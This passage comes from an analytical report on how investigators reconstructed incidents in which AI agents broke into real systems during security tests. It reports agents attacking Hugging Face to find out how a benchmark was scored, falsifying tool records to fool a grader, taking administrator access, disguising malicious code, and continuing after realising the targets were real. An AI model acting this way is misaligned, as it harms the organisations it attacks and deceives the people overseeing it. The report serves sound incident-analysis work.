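The number of messages depends on what counts as a message. The main board contained about 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files that agents had split up to send. After joining the fragments, Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files.

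### Putting the events in order

The transcripts from OpenAI gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times in the time available, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them. When a tool result contained the current time, they used it as a fixed point, then spaced the steps between fixed points evenly. For example, if an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120, they would date step 105 to 14:02:30. The estimate would be wrong if a single command had taken most of those ten minutes.

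To test the method, they hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimated it from the surrounding ones. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, although the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to occur close together, so the test gives little evidence of how accurate the estimates are over long stretches without one. OpenAI also checked 20 actions by looking up their exact times. The known times were accurate to within seconds and the estimates to within a few minutes.

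The estimated times are accurate enough to show that hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face during 11 July, but not to show which of two agents acted first if their actions were a minute apart. In one case, an agent appeared to have falsified a tool record before the message board existed. Wijk and colleagues think this was an error, possibly in the estimated time.

Wijk and colleagues relied on Hugging Face's and OpenAI's timelines of the intrusion for some technical details that the transcripts lacked. They could also check part of Hugging Face's timeline against the transcripts. The company reports that it cut off access on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents discovering that their credentials no longer worked.

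The attack's activity had already fallen sharply by 13 July because many agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. By early that day, all eleven agents that an AI analyst had identified as the main coordinators had stopped. Someone with only Hugging Face's log could have mistaken the drop for a retreat or a successful defence. The transcripts show that the runs ended, but not why. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an external process stopped them.

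### Falsified entries and unreliable analysts

Agents had deliberately falsified tool records in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. They did this to make it look as if they had solved their tasks legitimately, because they wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts. Every falsification that Wijk and colleagues found was a small, obvious test. The agents did not seem inclined to alter their reasoning text, and some described their tests in it, so the reasoning could reveal a false tool result in the same transcript.

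The true number is probably higher, because the search that found the 96 transcripts missed several known cases. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsification entirely. Wijk and colleagues also note that sufficiently sophisticated falsification might not be detectable from the transcript. Telemetry that the agents could not alter would be a better test, but the investigators relied mainly on the transcripts and the message board.

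Wijk and colleagues could not completely trust the message board either. Agents had gained administrator access to the system it ran on by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete or edit messages, but never saw one succeed. They think significant changes are unlikely but cannot rule them out.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI analysts running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The analysts used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript, although the total also includes work on the messages. They produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to use the results of some searches.

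One analyst left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked samples of the analysts' work, but they do not report an error rate for the search that produced the count of 700 attackers, so readers can't correct that count for judge error.

Wijk and colleagues also found that the analysts were credulous and often adopted the perspective of the agent they were reading about. For example, one agent submitted harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, but the analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the submission.

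About 5% of the agents in the break-in were GPT-5.6 Sol, so as an analyst it was partly assessing copies of itself. Using a model from another developer would have avoided this. The investigators found no sign that the analysts had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie.

### What the agents knew and wanted

In all three cases, investigators needed transcripts to explain the agents' behaviour. Hugging Face's logs could show what the agents had accessed, but not that they were looking for information about how ExploitGym scored its tasks. Wijk and colleagues inferred this from the agents' messages and raw reasoning. The same material shows that agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task and joined in anyway.

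In Anthropic's incidents, the main uncertainty was whether the models knew that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs but continued. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 recognised early in its run that its plan would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

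The evidence about belief is strongest for the research model, because its behaviour changed when its stated belief did. Mythos 5's stated belief also fits what it did, but an agent looking for an excuse to continue might have written the same reasoning. Varying how realistic the environment looked and checking whether the model's behaviour changed would help to distinguish these explanations.

UK AISI had weaker evidence about the same model's reasoning because it received only summaries, written by a smaller Anthropic model. The Record reports that this smaller model at one point refused to continue, writing that it would not help with deceiving people or evading security measures, and later resumed. UK AISI took this as evidence that Mythos 5's reasoning was deceptive.

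The refusal is reasonable evidence that the reasoning contained a plan to deceive somebody. It does not show whether Mythos 5 thought that person was real, because a plan to deceive a fictional character could trigger the same refusal. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and describes the evidence so far as mixed.

Readers of the published accounts have even less evidence. OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues to publish only 30 passages of raw reasoning, and they had to paraphrase the rest. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the affected organisations, but planned to release one with light redactions. Both Anthropic and UK AISI were arranging independent reviews by METR when they published.

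### Why the three cases are not a controlled comparison

UK AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, while Anthropic found unauthorised access in 0.004% of the runs it reviewed. UK AISI counted failed attempts as well as successful ones, whereas Anthropic counted only runs in which a model got into an organisation's systems. The tasks, instructions and models also differed. The two percentages therefore do not show that agents behaved worse in UK AISI's runs.

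Comparing the same model across the cases does not solve the problem, because the conditions also differed. Anthropic told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, while UK AISI deliberately gave it access. UK AISI and OpenAI both tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but only OpenAI's agents had hundreds of other agents urging them on.

Even comparisons within a single investigation can mislead. At UK AISI, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. That agent's decision may therefore have contributed to the unsanctioned action in several of the nine runs.

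Anthropic suggests that its results are consistent with newer models behaving more appropriately, but warns that its incidents were not a controlled experiment. Only the research model stopped, and it had only one run, so the result is compatible with almost any stopping rate above 2.5%.

The cases also appear to share a cause, since many of the agents could not complete their tasks as intended. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into by the specified method. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, the model turned to the internet after failing to reach its simulated target. UK AISI found that faulty instructions had made some agents believe there was no legitimate solution.

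The investigators focused on agents that had misbehaved, so these observations do not show that impossible tasks make misconduct more likely. Testing this would require comparing how often agents misbehave on impossible and solvable tasks. UK AISI notes that agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed, so impossible tasks cannot explain all of the misconduct. Willison places more weight on the test conditions and considers the attacks unsurprising when agents have open internet access and the developers' safety filters are off. Running the same tasks with restricted internet access or with the filters on would show how much each condition matters.

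The cases also do not show whether telemetry or transcript searches are better at finding misconduct. They became public because somebody found them, so incidents that both methods missed are absent.

### What investigators need developers to keep

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, published a list of the information that investigators need a year before these investigations. They divide the causes of incidents into three groups:

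- **System factors:** how developers trained and built the agent.
- **Contextual factors:** the task, tools and information that the agent had.
- **Cognitive errors:** failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. Ezell and colleagues use the term for observable mistakes and do not assume that agents think like people.

In Anthropic's incidents, the models had an open connection but were told that it did not exist. Both the connection and the instructions were contextual factors. Mythos 5 made an error of understanding when it concluded that it was in a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real but chose to continue, which was an error of decision.

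Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools. They also want developers to be able to give investigators access to the same model version. The investigations of 2026 lacked some of this material.

| What to keep | Why investigators need it | What was missing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning text | To judge what the agent understood | UK AISI had only summaries of Mythos 5's reasoning |
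| The time of each action | To put events in order | The transcripts from OpenAI had times only for the start and end of each run |
| Access to the model | To rerun the task under different conditions | Wijk and colleagues could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| The state of tools before, during and after use | To establish what the agent changed or left behind | OpenAI's switch to a fresh software store erased the earlier messages |

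Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers limit the cost and the privacy risk by keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if an investigation becomes necessary. They cite Anthropic's policy at the time, which was to store inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules.

If Anthropic had applied a 30-day limit to its evaluation transcripts, it would have deleted those from the April runs before it searched for them in July. Extending the period after an incident would not have helped, because nobody yet knew there had been one. Ezell and colleagues also suggest keeping logs for longer wherever incidents are more likely or could be more severe, even if nobody has reported a problem, which would cover security tests of powerful agents.

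Their list has no separate entry for network telemetry, which triggered the alert at UK AISI. Developers should also keep this telemetry for at least as long as the transcripts, so that investigators who find a suspicious run months later can check what left the machine.
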